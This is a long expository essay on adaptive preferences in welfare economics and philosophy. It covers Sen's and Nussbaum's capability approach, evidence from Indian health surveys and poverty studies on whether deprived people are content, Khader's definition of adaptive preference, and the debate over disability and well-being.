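There are indefinitely many functionings, or things a person does or is, so choosing which to count is already a value judgement. Sen described two ways to make it. *Self-evaluation* uses the person's own values, and *standard-evaluation* uses those that her society widely shares. He declined to say which is better in general, since they answer different questions. As an example of standard-evaluation, he cited Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley's survey of what people in Britain regarded as necessities in the 1980s. About a seventh of the population fell below the minimum that the answers implied.

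He also thought we could often compare lives without exact weights. If one life is at least as good as another in every respect that counts, and better in at least one, it ranks higher no matter how we weigh schooling against meals. When each life is better in some respect, we can try a range of plausible weights or admit that we can't rank them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes this openness as deliberate, and says it attracted criticism and led Nussbaum to develop her own version of the approach. But adaptation can affect both of Sen's sources. A poor woman's own values may have shrunk along with her wants, and she may have learned to expect little from the values of her society.

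### Vasanti and Jayamma

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes two Indian women whose lives show how much people can adapt to mistreatment. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but that women who depended on men had to put up with them. She did not see herself as having rights that he was violating. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while hers supported the children and she did all the housework. She did not protest, and apparently none of this struck her as wrong.

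Vasanti more or less fits Sen's description, because she could see that something in her life was bad and had given up hope of changing it. Jayamma is a harder case for him. If she had no view that her pay was unjust, fearless reflection would not have revealed one. She would probably have taken higher pay if the kiln had offered it, so it isn't obvious that she *preferred* to earn less than the men. Still, she lacked a sense of grievance, so a survey of her satisfaction with her treatment could easily have missed the problem.

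Nussbaum argued that counting only well-informed desires would not help, since Jayamma already knew what the men earned. To get the right answer about her, a desire-satisfaction theorist would have to ask what she would want if she had not grown up among people who treated women as inferior, or if she were not afraid. Asking this relies on a moral view about how people ought to treat one another, which does not come from anybody's desires. The economist John Harsanyi had already partly relied on such a view when he proposed excluding malicious desires. Nussbaum thought it more honest to state the moral view openly.

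She did so with a list of ten central capabilities that a decent society owes to every citizen:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes reflecting critically on how to live
- affiliation with others
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Each capability has a minimum level, and a society can't make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. Vasanti was below the minimum for bodily integrity because her husband could beat her and nobody stopped him. Jayamma was below the minimum for control over her environment, which includes the chance to work on equal terms. Both judgements hold whether or not the women complained.

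The list also lets Nussbaum say which adaptations are worrying. She did not think that all of them are. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she is probably better off for having dropped the idea. Giving up on bodily safety is different, because bodily safety is on the list and operatic fame is not. (Serene Khader, a philosopher, later built a definition of adaptive preference on a related thought.)

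Nussbaum justified her list mainly by appealing to considered judgement about what a life of human dignity requires, but she also gave people's desires a supporting role. Women who have learned to read, or gained some independence, seldom want to go back, which is some evidence that they have learned something. This evidence is not decisive, because people can also adapt to new circumstances, as Elster's farm labourer might adapt to the city.

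### How adaptation gets back in

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, identifies two ways in which adaptation can affect the capability approach itself.

A problem arises if people choose the list of capabilities democratically. A group whose members grew up with low ambitions may leave out capabilities they think are beyond them, even if social change could put those within reach. For example, a village might have to choose between a plan that improves everyone's diet a little and one that leaves diets as they are but lets girls attend secondary school. If the villagers have never thought of schooling as something for girls, they may leave it off their list. The first plan is then better in one respect and worse in none, so Sen's rule ranks it higher without weighing one capability against another, and the ranking doesn't show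 that schooling was left out.

Nussbaum avoids this problem because her list doesn't depend on a vote. The other problem, that people may have a capability but not use it because they have adapted, affects her as much as it affects Sen. A woman in a household with plenty of food may have grown up believing that women should eat last and eat little. Nobody would stop her from eating more, so her capability set includes being nourished, as does that of the man who fasts, and anyone who respects his choice seems bound to respect hers. We could look at functionings instead and count her as deprived because she is undernourished, but then we would have to count him as deprived too. Sen's richer description doesn't separate them either, since both turn down food they could eat.

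Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's finding that past deprivation strongly influenced which British sixteen-year-olds stayed in full-time education, even among those who had the option. We should check that they really had it. If a boy's parents needed his wages, he was not free to stay at school in the relevant sense, and we don't need adaptation to explain why he left.

Nussbaum could say that the woman who eats last does lack a capability, practical reason, if she has never had a real chance to question the rule she follows. That seems right for some women in her position, but others will have thought about the rule and kept it. To tell the two groups apart, we would need to know how each woman came to her view. Elster's definition had the same difficulty.

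For small projects, Robeyns recommends talking to people. Ina Conradie did this with women in a South African township, working with them on what they hoped for. Someone who starts to want more during these conversations has not simply had an outsider's list imposed on her, although an outsider did start them. With large datasets, researchers can check whether aspirations differ by class, caste or gender. Robeyns warns that this may identify adaptation without letting them remove its effects from the data. The comparison also depends on some group having adapted less than the others, since it would show no gap if everyone in a society had given up on the same thing.

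### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden objects that the approach allows society, or its theorists, to judge what is best for people and perhaps to restrict their liberty accordingly. Sen connects a person's well-being to her freedom to choose what she *has reason* to desire, and he looks to democratic politics to judge which desires those are. Sugden prefers the view he finds in the nineteenth-century liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill, which connects well-being to people's freedom to act on their own desires, whatever they are, provided that the initial distribution of resources is fair. This view doesn't require a collective judgement about what is valuable in life.

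Sugden thinks it is in people's interest to have more opportunities, because they can then satisfy whatever preferences they might turn out to have. He is not defending satisfaction as the measure of a good life. He can therefore agree that the starving woman who has embraced her hunger lacks something, without calling her preference defective.

Sugden disagrees with Sen about who decides which opportunities matter. A government can't provide every opportunity, so it needs a reason to build a school rather than subsidize a hundred new brands of soap. Sugden could leave that choice to individuals, each spending a fair share of resources. But in Sen's example of the cyclists, the disabled cyclist is less able to get about even with equal resources. If a fair share for that cyclist includes something extra, somebody has to judge that being able to get about is important enough to pay for.

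*Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* partly defends Sen and Nussbaum. It concludes that Sugden's objection succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen's approach, but that Sen himself rejects the approach on that reading because it leaves too little room for liberty. This fits his 1987 lecture, where he says that it is especially obnoxious for one person to violate another's freedom deliberately, even if people's overall freedom to do and be things is about the same. The objection has less force against a broader reading of Sen, and against Nussbaum, because she follows Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have as long as they don't harm others. Both she and Sen accept that officials could misuse the approach in the way Sugden fears.

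Nussbaum replies that governments should secure capabilities and leave adults to decide whether to use them. This works well for personal choices. Equal pay at the kiln would not have forced Jayamma to do anything, and a woman who is free to leave her husband may stay. The reply works less well when governments have to choose what to fund. Suppose most of the women in a district would rather have a new well than an office where wives can report violence, and there is money for only one. If the district already has enough clean water, Nussbaum's minimum for bodily integrity favours the office, and a planner who builds it has overruled what the women want. Vasanti eventually left her husband and later helped other women report violence to the police. She would presumably now approve of the planner's decision, but the planner could not have known beforehand how many of the others would come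 to agree with her.

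## Are deprived and subordinated people in fact content?

Sen and Nussbaum's argument works even if contented deprivation is rare, since one convincing case is enough to show that a satisfied person can be badly off. But a government deciding how far to trust its surveys needs to know how common such cases are.

Sen (1987) wrote in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, without hope of escaping their misery, resigned to fate, or willing to accept the established order as legitimate.

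One of these claims can be true when another is false. A woman who has given up hope may be miserable. Another may want a better life but not mention her back pain to an interviewer because she thinks everyone her age has it. Surveys can measure how much harm people report, how much they aspire to, or how satisfied they are, but we can't infer the others from a low result on one. Health is a good place to start because a doctor can check what people report.

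### Widows and widowers in Singur

Sen's best-known evidence comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. According to Sen, nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought the widows had come to accept poor health quietly. He did not believe they were so much healthier than the widowers, given how badly Indian society treated widows.

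A medical examination of the same people would have made this more convincing, because the two groups probably differed in other ways. Jensen notes in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that Indian husbands are on average about six years older than their wives, and that widowers remarry more often than widows. Some of the men still widowed in 1944 may have been too old or too ill to find another wife. This could explain part of the gap of almost twenty to one, though it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

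It also matters who answered the questions. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, analysed a 2014 national survey covering 333,104 people. The head of the household usually answered for everyone in it, and the odds of a recorded ailment were 1.68 times as high for people who answered for themselves. If the interviewers in Singur worked in a similar way, some of the widows' answers may have come from sons who thought their mothers were well. Even a widow who answered for herself may have described her family's welfare as well as her own. Sen mentions the common observation that a rural Indian woman asked about her own welfare may find the question unintelligible, or answer it for her whole family.

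Indian women are not always this silent about illness. In the 2014 survey they were slightly more likely than men to have a recorded ailment. Researchers can also check reports of illness without a doctor by seeing who later dies. *Widowhood status, morbidity and mortality in India* followed 82,607 adults between survey rounds in 2004–05 and 2011–12, and found that among those who had reported an illness, a larger proportion of widowed than married people had died. Widowed people's complaints therefore deserve to be taken seriously, though these deaths don't show how many others were ill and kept quiet.

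The Singur figures measure reports of harm rather than contentment, whatever explains them. A widow who told the interviewer she was well was not saying that she was content to be a widow or that she hoped for nothing better.

### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

In a 2002 article in the British Medical Journal, Sen made a similar argument about whole populations. Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, and also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where schools and medical care were very poor and lives were short, had one of the lowest. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans when compared disease by disease. Anyone who trusted the reports would have to conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

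Sen's explanation was that people with schooling and access to doctors are better able to recognise an illness, while people without them assume that treatable conditions are natural. He accepted that patients know some things better than any doctor, such as whether they are in pain. But he thought that planning health care around people's perceptions of their own health could be extremely misleading.

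The pattern dates back to at least 1973–74, when Kerala reported the most illness in a national survey and Bihar was near the bottom, as Srinivasan and colleagues show. Reported illness has also risen, from about 55 in every thousand Indians in 1995–96 to 89 in the countryside and 118 in the towns in 2014. India's statistical office suggested that people had become more conscious of their health. Srinivasan and colleagues are unconvinced, partly because the earlier survey ran for a whole year and the later one only from January to June.

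Some of the difference between the states may be real, because Keralans live longer and so more of them reach the age when arthritis and heart disease are common. But this can't be the whole explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for age, at least roughly, and the odds that a person in Bihar had a recent ailment were still less than a third of those in Kerala. Their results on how long illnesses last are inconclusive, because Kerala is near the bottom of the simple state averages but at the top once age and other differences are taken into account.

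If Sen's explanation is right, it describes ignorance rather than adaptation. Someone who doesn't know that his cough is curable still wants to be cured. He would probably take the cure if he were offered it and told what it does.

### Schooling and reported illness

Sen's explanation seems to imply that Indians with little schooling should report less illness than those with a lot. Subramanian and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, using large national surveys from the 1990s and 2004, and found the opposite. People with no formal education had 1.49 times the odds of reporting an illness compared with more educated people (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.56).

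Srinivasan and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2014 survey, but they describe it confusingly. They conclude that health and social status are positively associated, and they present this as the alternative that Sen's discussion suggests. By "health" they mean good health, so they found that people of low status report more illness, the reverse of what Sen's explanation would predict for individuals. The odds ratios are clearer. An odds ratio compares the odds of an answer in one group with the odds in a reference group, so a figure below 1 means that the answer was less common than in the reference group.

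| | Ailment in the last 15 days, all ages | "Poor" health, aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| No schooling (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Primary | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Secondary | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Beyond secondary | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Bihar, compared with Kerala | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Reported illness falls steadily as schooling rises, but it is much lower in Bihar than in Kerala, where people have far more schooling. Among people with the same schooling, those in households that spent more reported slightly more illness, perhaps because they could afford to see a doctor and find out what was wrong.

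### How both patterns can hold

An invented example shows that the two patterns are compatible. Suppose that people without schooling are ill more often everywhere, and that everyone within a state has the same idea of what counts as an illness. People report 90% of their illnesses in the healthier state and 40% in the less healthy state.

| | Healthier state | Less healthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with schooling | 80% | 30% |
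| Ill, with schooling | 20% | 25% |
| Ill, without schooling | 30% | 40% |
| Ill, everyone | 22% | 35.5% |
| Report illness, with schooling | 18% | 10% |
| Report illness, without schooling | 27% | 16% |
| Report illness, everyone | 19.8% | 14.2% |

Subramanian and colleagues found that, within each state, people without schooling report more illness than people with it. Sen found that people in healthier states report more illness than people in less healthy ones. These findings can both be true if standards for reporting illness vary mostly from place to place and much less between neighbours.

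There is some evidence that different groups rate the same health differently. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) used a 1995–96 survey that asked 33,940 people aged 60 and over to rate their health, and also recorded their disabilities, chronic diseases and hospital stays. Chen and Mahal assumed that people call their health poor if it is below a lower threshold, good if it is above a higher one, and fair if it is in between. They estimated these thresholds, and the weight people gave to each health problem, separately for different groups, then tested whether the separate estimates fitted the data significantly better than a single set for everyone. Region generally made a difference to how women rated their health, but within regions, sex and schooling made little difference.

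The method could miss a group that is uniformly stoical about its ailments, whether that group is a whole region or a class within one. If the people of one region set both thresholds lower by the same amount, their answers would be the same as if they were healthier.

Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, avoided part of this problem by describing the same imaginary states of health to 2,311 adults in five Indian states. Each person had to say how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years with, for example, severe pain and slight difficulty walking. An answer of seven years gives that condition a value of 0.7. The values depended on where people lived, their age and their religion, among other things, but not on their schooling or wealth. Another 301 people asked to be left out because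 they had not understood the task, and they may well have had less schooling than the rest.

People who were already ill gave the same imaginary conditions lower values than healthy people did. If illness generally taught people to mind illness less, we would expect the reverse. (Studies of people with disabilities often find something closer to that, though they ask about a condition the person actually has.)

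Ahn (2003), in *Assessing Self-Assessed Health Data*, concludes that culture and social environment influence how people rate their own health so much that comparisons between countries or regions are extremely unreliable. Sen's three-way comparison is best read as a demonstration of that unreliability, and we can't use it to measure how much illness people in Bihar had learned to live with.

### Comparing reports with measurements

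A better method is to examine the same people who gave the reports. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, used a 2010 survey of older people in four states, in which staff took each person's blood pressure three times. The analysis covered 1,149 people aged 45 to 85.

| | Reported high blood pressure | Had it when measured | Measured cases that went unreported |
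|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Punjab | 20% | 54% | 75% |
| Karnataka | 16% | 41% | 74% |
| Rajasthan | 3% | 47% | 94% |

By their own reports, people in Rajasthan were by far the healthiest of the four groups and Keralans the least healthy. The measurements show that Keralans had the least high blood pressure. This is the reversal Sen described, and here there is a cuff and a gauge to confirm it. (Kerala's two figures match only by chance. Over half of the Keralans with high readings did not report the condition, while 28% of those with normal readings did, some of them perhaps because their treatment was working.)

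Across all four states, 17% reported high blood pressure, but 43% had it. People who reported it were only about 17 percentage points more likely to have it than people who did not report it. A researcher who used these reports to estimate the effect of high blood pressure on employment, for example, would therefore get a figure about 83% too small.

But the interviewers had asked people whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure. Someone who never sees a doctor has to say no. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so people may have nothing to get used to. Well-off people miss it too, and Onur and Velamuri note that a study in England found a gap of similar size. The survey also tested people's lungs and found an even wider gap, with 4% reporting chronic lung disease and 43% showing signs of it, but only about half the sample had valid results.

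This explanation only loosely fits the characteristics of the people who missed their condition. Literate people were about seven percentage points less likely to miss it, and women were slightly less likely than men. Neither years of schooling nor household spending made a clear difference. But an earlier comparison that Onur and Velamuri cite found more under-reporting among poorer and less educated Indians. If that is generally true, people without schooling report more illness than others and still leave more of it out, so their real disadvantage is larger than the surveys suggest.

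People are much less likely to overlook an obvious harm. In the 2014 survey, people over 60 who were confined to bed, to their homes or to a wheelchair had eleven times the odds of calling their health poor. That figure is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the adaptation claim, on which people come to regard almost anything as normal.

People can still be harmed by believing they are well. *In general, how do you feel today?* presents the view that perceived health is worth measuring for its own sake because it largely determines whether people seek care. A man in Rajasthan who feels fine will not ask for blood pressure tablets, and if his neighbours feel fine too, nobody will campaign for a clinic. Deprivation can therefore persist because people report little harm, even if nobody is especially satisfied.

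### Do people get used to being poor?

Researchers have no instrument for checking how satisfied someone is, but they can ask the same person about it every year. This removes one difficulty in comparing Kerala and Bihar, since a person who gives generous ratings will probably do so every time.

Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. In simplified form, the approach is to estimate

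satisfaction = a + b₁ (first year of poverty) + b₂ (second year) + b₃ (third year) + …

where a is the person's own usual level, and only the term for her current year of poverty applies. If becoming poor makes people less satisfied, b₁ will be negative. If they then get used to it, b₂ and b₃ will be closer and closer to zero. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi found that satisfaction dropped when people became poor, and dropped further the poorer they were, but they found little sign of recovery for as long as the poverty lasted. Tania Burchardt had earlier reported something similar from British data, in which people got used to rising incomes more readily than to falling ones.

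These studies measure satisfaction itself, and they are strong evidence against the idea that people routinely become content with poverty. But they don't quite cover the people Sen had in mind. Most of the Germans had once been better off and lived among people who still were. Like the fox, they had lost something, whereas Jayamma had never had equal pay and knew no woman who did. Someone born into poverty has no level of satisfaction from before it to compare with, so this method can't show whether she has adapted.

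In *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World* (2008), the economist Angus Deaton used a Gallup poll that asked adults in 132 countries to place their lives on a ladder from zero, the worst possible life for them, to ten, the best. The average answer was almost one step higher for each doubling of a country's income per head, among poor and rich countries alike. If people adapted completely to the poverty of the country they grew up in, the averages would be about the same everywhere. People may still adapt partly, since the gaps might have been wider if they didn't adapt at all.

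In the same poll, Kenyans were about as satisfied with their health as Britons, and more satisfied than Americans. People in poor countries thus seem to judge their health by a local standard, much as Sen suspected, but they place their lives as a whole well down the ladder. A survey of satisfaction with health alone would have missed most of what they thought was wrong.

Ed Diener and colleagues, using Gallup's data, found that income predicts where people place themselves on the ladder much better than it predicts whether they enjoyed themselves the day before. A poor man may be cheerful most evenings and still judge that his life is going badly. Sen distinguished being happy from valuing one's life in the same way, and people who answer these surveys seem able to distinguish them too.

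For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 very poor people in Calcutta who lived in slums, worked in brothels or slept on the streets. On average, they rated their lives as a whole slightly below neutral, and lower than better-off people did. But their average ratings of particular parts of their lives were above neutral, which the researchers thought was partly due to close relationships. People often cite this result as evidence that the very poor are happier than one would expect, which is fair within limits. But a woman who is pleased with her friends and unhappy with her life has not adapted to sleeping on the pavement, and may simply have good friends. The sample was also small, and people who agree to long interviews may be more cheerful than those who don't.

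### Aiming lower

People can lower their aspirations without becoming more satisfied. Burchardt's finding about sixteen-year-olds, which Robeyns cited, comes from the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in Britain in a single week of that year. The finding is about aspirations and doesn't show that those who left school were happy to leave.

People may also plan for less than they want. A girl who has seen her older cousins leave university with debts and no better jobs may plan to start work at sixteen because she has judged her chances correctly. If she would still like a degree, she is resigned rather than adapted. An interviewer could tell only by asking both what she would like and what she expects, and many surveys of aspirations blur the two.

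When researchers ask poor people what they want, the answers are often ambitious. The development researcher David Clark asked people in two poor South African communities what a good life requires, and jobs, housing and education were among the most common answers. These people had not reduced their wants to two meals and a dry roof. Clark observes in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that the idea that poor people suppress their wants and hopes is nonetheless widespread in development ethics, and that writers often cite it as one of the main reasons for preferring the capability approach to measures of utility.

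People may say they want a house when an interviewer asks, but hardly think of one otherwise. Sen's claim was partly about courage, and listing the ingredients of a good life for a visiting researcher takes little of it. But rarely thinking about a house would again be resignation, or something near it, and would leave the person's own ranking of lives unchanged.

### Defending the system

Researchers have more directly tested Sen's claim that deprived people may accept the established order as legitimate. System justification theory, which Kay and colleagues drew on in their election study, has a bold version called the *status-legitimacy hypothesis*, which holds that people at the bottom of a society sometimes defend it more strongly than people at the top. The reasoning, which comes from cognitive dissonance theory, is that people who go along with a system that treats them badly feel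 a conflict that people it treats well do not, and they can ease it by deciding that the system is fair.

In 2003, John Jost and colleagues reported some evidence, mostly from surveys in the United States, that low-status groups can be more supportive of the social system than high-status groups. *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (Brandt, 2013) tested this much more widely, using decades of American surveys and the World Values Survey, which together covered 151,794 people. Mark Brandt compared trust and confidence in government and other institutions across groups defined by income, education, social class, race and gender. He found no consistent tendency for low-status groups to show more support. The differences were usually small, and in some cases high-status groups showed more.

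Later work has mostly agreed, with complications. In *Testing the Status-Legitimacy Hypothesis in China*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that people with lower incomes and less education defended the system more, as the hypothesis predicts, but people who *saw themselves* as low in status defended it less. Dissonance doesn't easily explain this, because people who feel their low position most keenly should have the most discomfort to relieve, while poor people who don't feel poor may have little.

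Brandt's result doesn't rule out that low-status people think their society fairer than it is. They could all do so and still think it less fair than the people at the top do. Sen wrote only that unequal orders often survive "by making allies out of the deprived", which doesn't require the deprived to support the order more than the privileged do. Trust in government is also a rough measure of whether people accept their own place. Knowing that Vasanti had confidence in the Indian parliament, for example, would have revealed very little about what she thought of her husband.

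## How can an adaptive preference be told from a reasonable one?

Surveys describe groups, but an aid worker or a doctor has to decide about one person at a time. A woman says she would rather not leave her husband, go back to school or have an operation. She may have adapted to a bad situation, or she may have good reasons an outsider doesn't know. An outsider who mistakes a reasonable preference for an adaptive one insults her and may make her life worse. The opposite mistake leaves her in a situation she might have been glad to escape.

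### Khader's definition

As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains, Serene Khader's 2011 book of the same name rejects most of Elster's account. Khader denies that adaptive preferences have to be unconscious or irrational, or that the person must have come to think less of what she can't have. On her definition, a preference is adaptive if

1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, roughly a minimally good life;
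2. the person formed it in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing; and
3. we believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

A woman may believe that women should eat last and eat little, although her household has plenty of food. Her preference is adaptive for three reasons. She is undernourished, so the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing. She formed it in a family that put women's needs after men's. And she might well change her mind if she discussed the rule with other women and spent some time in a household where everyone ate together. A man who fasts for religious reasons may be just as thin, but his preference is not adaptive if he grew up well fed and free to question his religion. We could not tell these two people apart using Sen's description of functionings.

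Khader's definition is narrower than Pettigrew's because it covers only preferences that are bad for the person. The fox has no adaptive preference if he can find his dinner elsewhere. Her definition is also wider, since the person need not have formed the preference because an option was closed. Khader even avoids saying that the bad conditions caused it, since she does not want to portray people with such preferences as mere victims. This makes the definition seem too broad. Suppose a boy in a very poor village takes up smoking to impress his friends, just as a boy in a rich suburb might. His preference is bad for him, he formed it in bad conditions, and a good doctor in a better-off place could perhaps talk him out of it. It seems to count as adaptive, although his poverty had nothing to do with it.

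Khader's definition also implies that a preference nobody could shift is not adaptive, however much harm it does. If the woman would go on eating very little whatever she heard and wherever she lived, her preference would not be adaptive. This respects convictions that people would keep in good conditions, but it makes the diagnosis partly a prediction, which an outsider may be able to check only by trying to change her mind.

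### Three common mistakes

Khader thinks that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none, and she describes three ways they do this. One is to mistake a constraint in someone's surroundings for a fact about her mind. Suppose a girl leaves school at twelve because the nearest secondary school is fifteen kilometres away and there is no bus. An aid worker would be making this mistake if he concluded that her family doesn't value education. The family only preferred leaving school to the other options they had, such as letting her walk thirty kilometres a day, so their choice doesn't show whether they would send her to a school in the next street.

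Outsiders also overlook sensible trade-offs, which is easy to do if they think of flourishing as a single quantity rather than several goods. In Khader's example, a woman risks infection with HIV because insisting on protected sex would anger her husband. She may care a great deal about her health and have decided to risk it rather than lose her income and her physical safety, even if she seems indifferent to it or unable to stand up for herself. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the example odd, because physical safety might be what matters most. The woman would then simply be choosing the lesser evil, a later death from HIV over an earlier one from hunger or assault. On either description, she would gain little from a lecture on the dangers of HIV and might gain more from an income of her own.

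It is not clear that such a choice should ever count as an adaptive preference. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who cannot feed her daughter and realizes that the girl will survive only if she marries a man with a secure income. The paper argues that forced trade-offs are not adaptive preferences, and proposes reserving the term for certain psychological traits. Khader accepts that a person with an adaptive preference can still choose rationally, and recommends that outsiders then change only her circumstances. Her reviewer objects that if nothing is wrong with the preference itself, we should call it a choice made in bad conditions. It is hard to see what Khader gains by resisting this. The mother would presumably keep her daughter at home if she had enough food. In this she resembles the man in Pettigrew's example who gives up relationships with men to keep his place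 in the community, and whose preferences have not adapted.

The remaining mistake is to see an unfamiliar kind of good life as a deprived one. A housing official may think that a herder who turns down a house in town has learned to expect too little, when she actually likes moving with her animals and finds the houses cramped. This mistake is harder to avoid than the others because the official may know exactly what she could have had and still be unable to imagine why anyone would refuse it. The herder may also be right about the house but still live too far from a clinic, so an outsider can't accept or reject her way of life as a whole.

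### Examining a preference together

Khader's remedy, which she calls *deliberative perfectionism*, is for outsiders to examine the preference together with the people who hold it. Perfectionism, in political philosophy, is the view that public institutions may act on an idea of what makes a life good. Khader starts with an intentionally vague and minimal idea of a good life. Outsiders use it to notice that something may be wrong, then work out with the people concerned what a flourishing life would be for them, what stands in its way and how to change that.

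An aid worker who visits the household where women eat last might begin by saying that adults need enough food. One woman might answer that a bride who takes a second helping will have trouble with her mother-in-law for weeks. Another might say that she fasts on certain days and eats well on the rest. A third might never have considered the matter, and find on reflection that she can't defend the rule. An outsider would have seen the same food on all three plates, but only the third woman has clearly adapted in a way that discussion alone could change.

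*The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020) gives a further argument for asking, which is that oppressed people who seem to be wrong about what would improve their lives are often correctly judging what they would lose from a change. Khader borrows an example from the philosopher Uma Narayan about women who veil partly because they live on income from a shrine, which attracts money only as long as the women are visibly pure. Closing the shrine might weaken an oppressive custom, but it would also leave these women poorer. An outsider who put their resistance down to adaptation would never learn this, and the women would be unlikely to support a reform that took away their income.

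Khader also thinks that people with adaptive preferences fail to want some things that are good for them but still want others. A woman who thinks it right to eat last may also hide some of her wages from her husband or fight to keep her daughter in school, and an outsider can build on what she already wants. Khader rejects the view, which she attributes to Sen and Nussbaum among others, that such people generally fail to want what is good for them. The reviewer agrees that the failure is selective but doubts that Sen or Nussbaum ever missed this.

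The method has limits. Khader admits that some people really do not prefer to flourish, and regards them as the difficult cases for her theory. Her reviewer suggests asking whether their preferences also harm others by keeping an oppressive practice going. For example, a mother-in-law's preferences might do this if she makes her son's wife eat last. Khader answers the charge that outsiders are imposing their own culture by saying that her idea of flourishing is too minimal to belong to any one culture. This answer is fair, but the more minimal the idea is, the fewer disagreements it can settle. Hardly anyone denies that adults need food, but people disagree much more about whether a woman who obeys her husband in everything can flourish.

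If the aid worker controls a budget, the women have a reason to agree with her whatever they think. In conversation, they may then give the answers she hoped for even if their preferences haven't changed.

### Disability

Khader's method relies on rough agreement about what a bad life lacks, and that agreement breaks down over disability. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would have considered their daily lives undesirable. Tom Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, replied that there was no real paradox. The 54.3% figure shows that many disabled people disagree with what others assume about their lives, but it doesn't show that disabled people are generally content, since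 nearly half did not rate their lives so highly.

Jessica Begon writes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that a growing number of studies suggest disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many also object to the idea that their conditions need curing, and refuse cures. Yet most people without disabilities, and some people with them, think of disability as a tragedy. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that disabled people have adapted, as Sen thought the widows of Singur had, so their contentment is poor evidence of how well they are doing.

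In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) rejects this explanation, arguing that it assumes what it is supposed to prove. People adapt to all sorts of permanent facts about themselves, and usually nobody objects. Most women are glad to be women, and we don't discount what they say just because they never had the chance to be men. To treat a deaf man's contentment as suspect, we need some reason to think that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, but that is what he and his critics disagree about. If the critics have independent evidence that deafness is bad for people, the claim about adaptation adds little. If they don't, they are relying on the opinion that the deaf man's testimony was meant to challenge.

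A defender of the explanation could try to avoid that assumption by returning to Elster's idea that a preference is suspect if an unconscious process formed it. But that would also cast doubt on most people's contentment with their height, sex and home town. And setting aside what deaf people say would only remove evidence. It would give us no more reason to believe hearing people, who have their own reasons for misjudging a life they have never lived.

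Barnes's argument is strongest on whether a disabled person is happy with her life or values being as she is, and weaker on the claim that she would have been no better off without the disability. A woman who has been blind from birth knows what her life is like far better than a sighted stranger does, but to compare it with a sighted life she would need to know what both are like. The stranger, who has only ever been sighted, has the same problem. People who lost their sight as adults have lived both lives, though their memories of being sighted may have changed.

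Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu have challenged Barnes's wider view, on which disability is a way of being different that does not by itself make a person worse off. If that view is right, it might seem permissible to cause someone to be disabled, or wrong to remove a disability. Barnes had argued that her view need not have these implications, and that critics who simply call them unacceptable are begging the question. Kahane and Savulescu deny that this begs the question. Barnes replies that they misread both her paper and the view it describes, and that they underestimate how unusual the evidence is in debates about disability. Much of the dispute is about how far to trust the conviction that causing disability is wrong. Most people are very sure of it, but they might be less sure if they had never learned to see disabled lives as tragic. They may also have another reason to oppose causing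 disability, since it is wrong to alter someone's body without permission even if the change leaves them no worse off.

### Two questions that need different evidence

Barnes warns that the idea of adaptive preferences can entrench existing biases when people misapply it. Begon takes the warning seriously but doesn't want to give up the idea, because mistreatment would then go unnoticed whenever its victims didn't complain. She proposes separating the question of how well a person's life is going from the question of what society owes that person. Someone's preferences can be a good guide to one question but not the other.

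Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair lives in a town where no bus has a ramp. He has friends nearby, enjoys his evenings and says he has no wish to travel. He may be right that his life is going well, but the town council would still be wrong to conclude that it owes him no ramps. Begon would call his preference *justice-adaptive*, meaning that it is an unreliable guide to what he is entitled to. It would be *well-being-adaptive* only if it were also an unreliable guide to his own good, because he had formed it through the kind of flawed process that Elster described.

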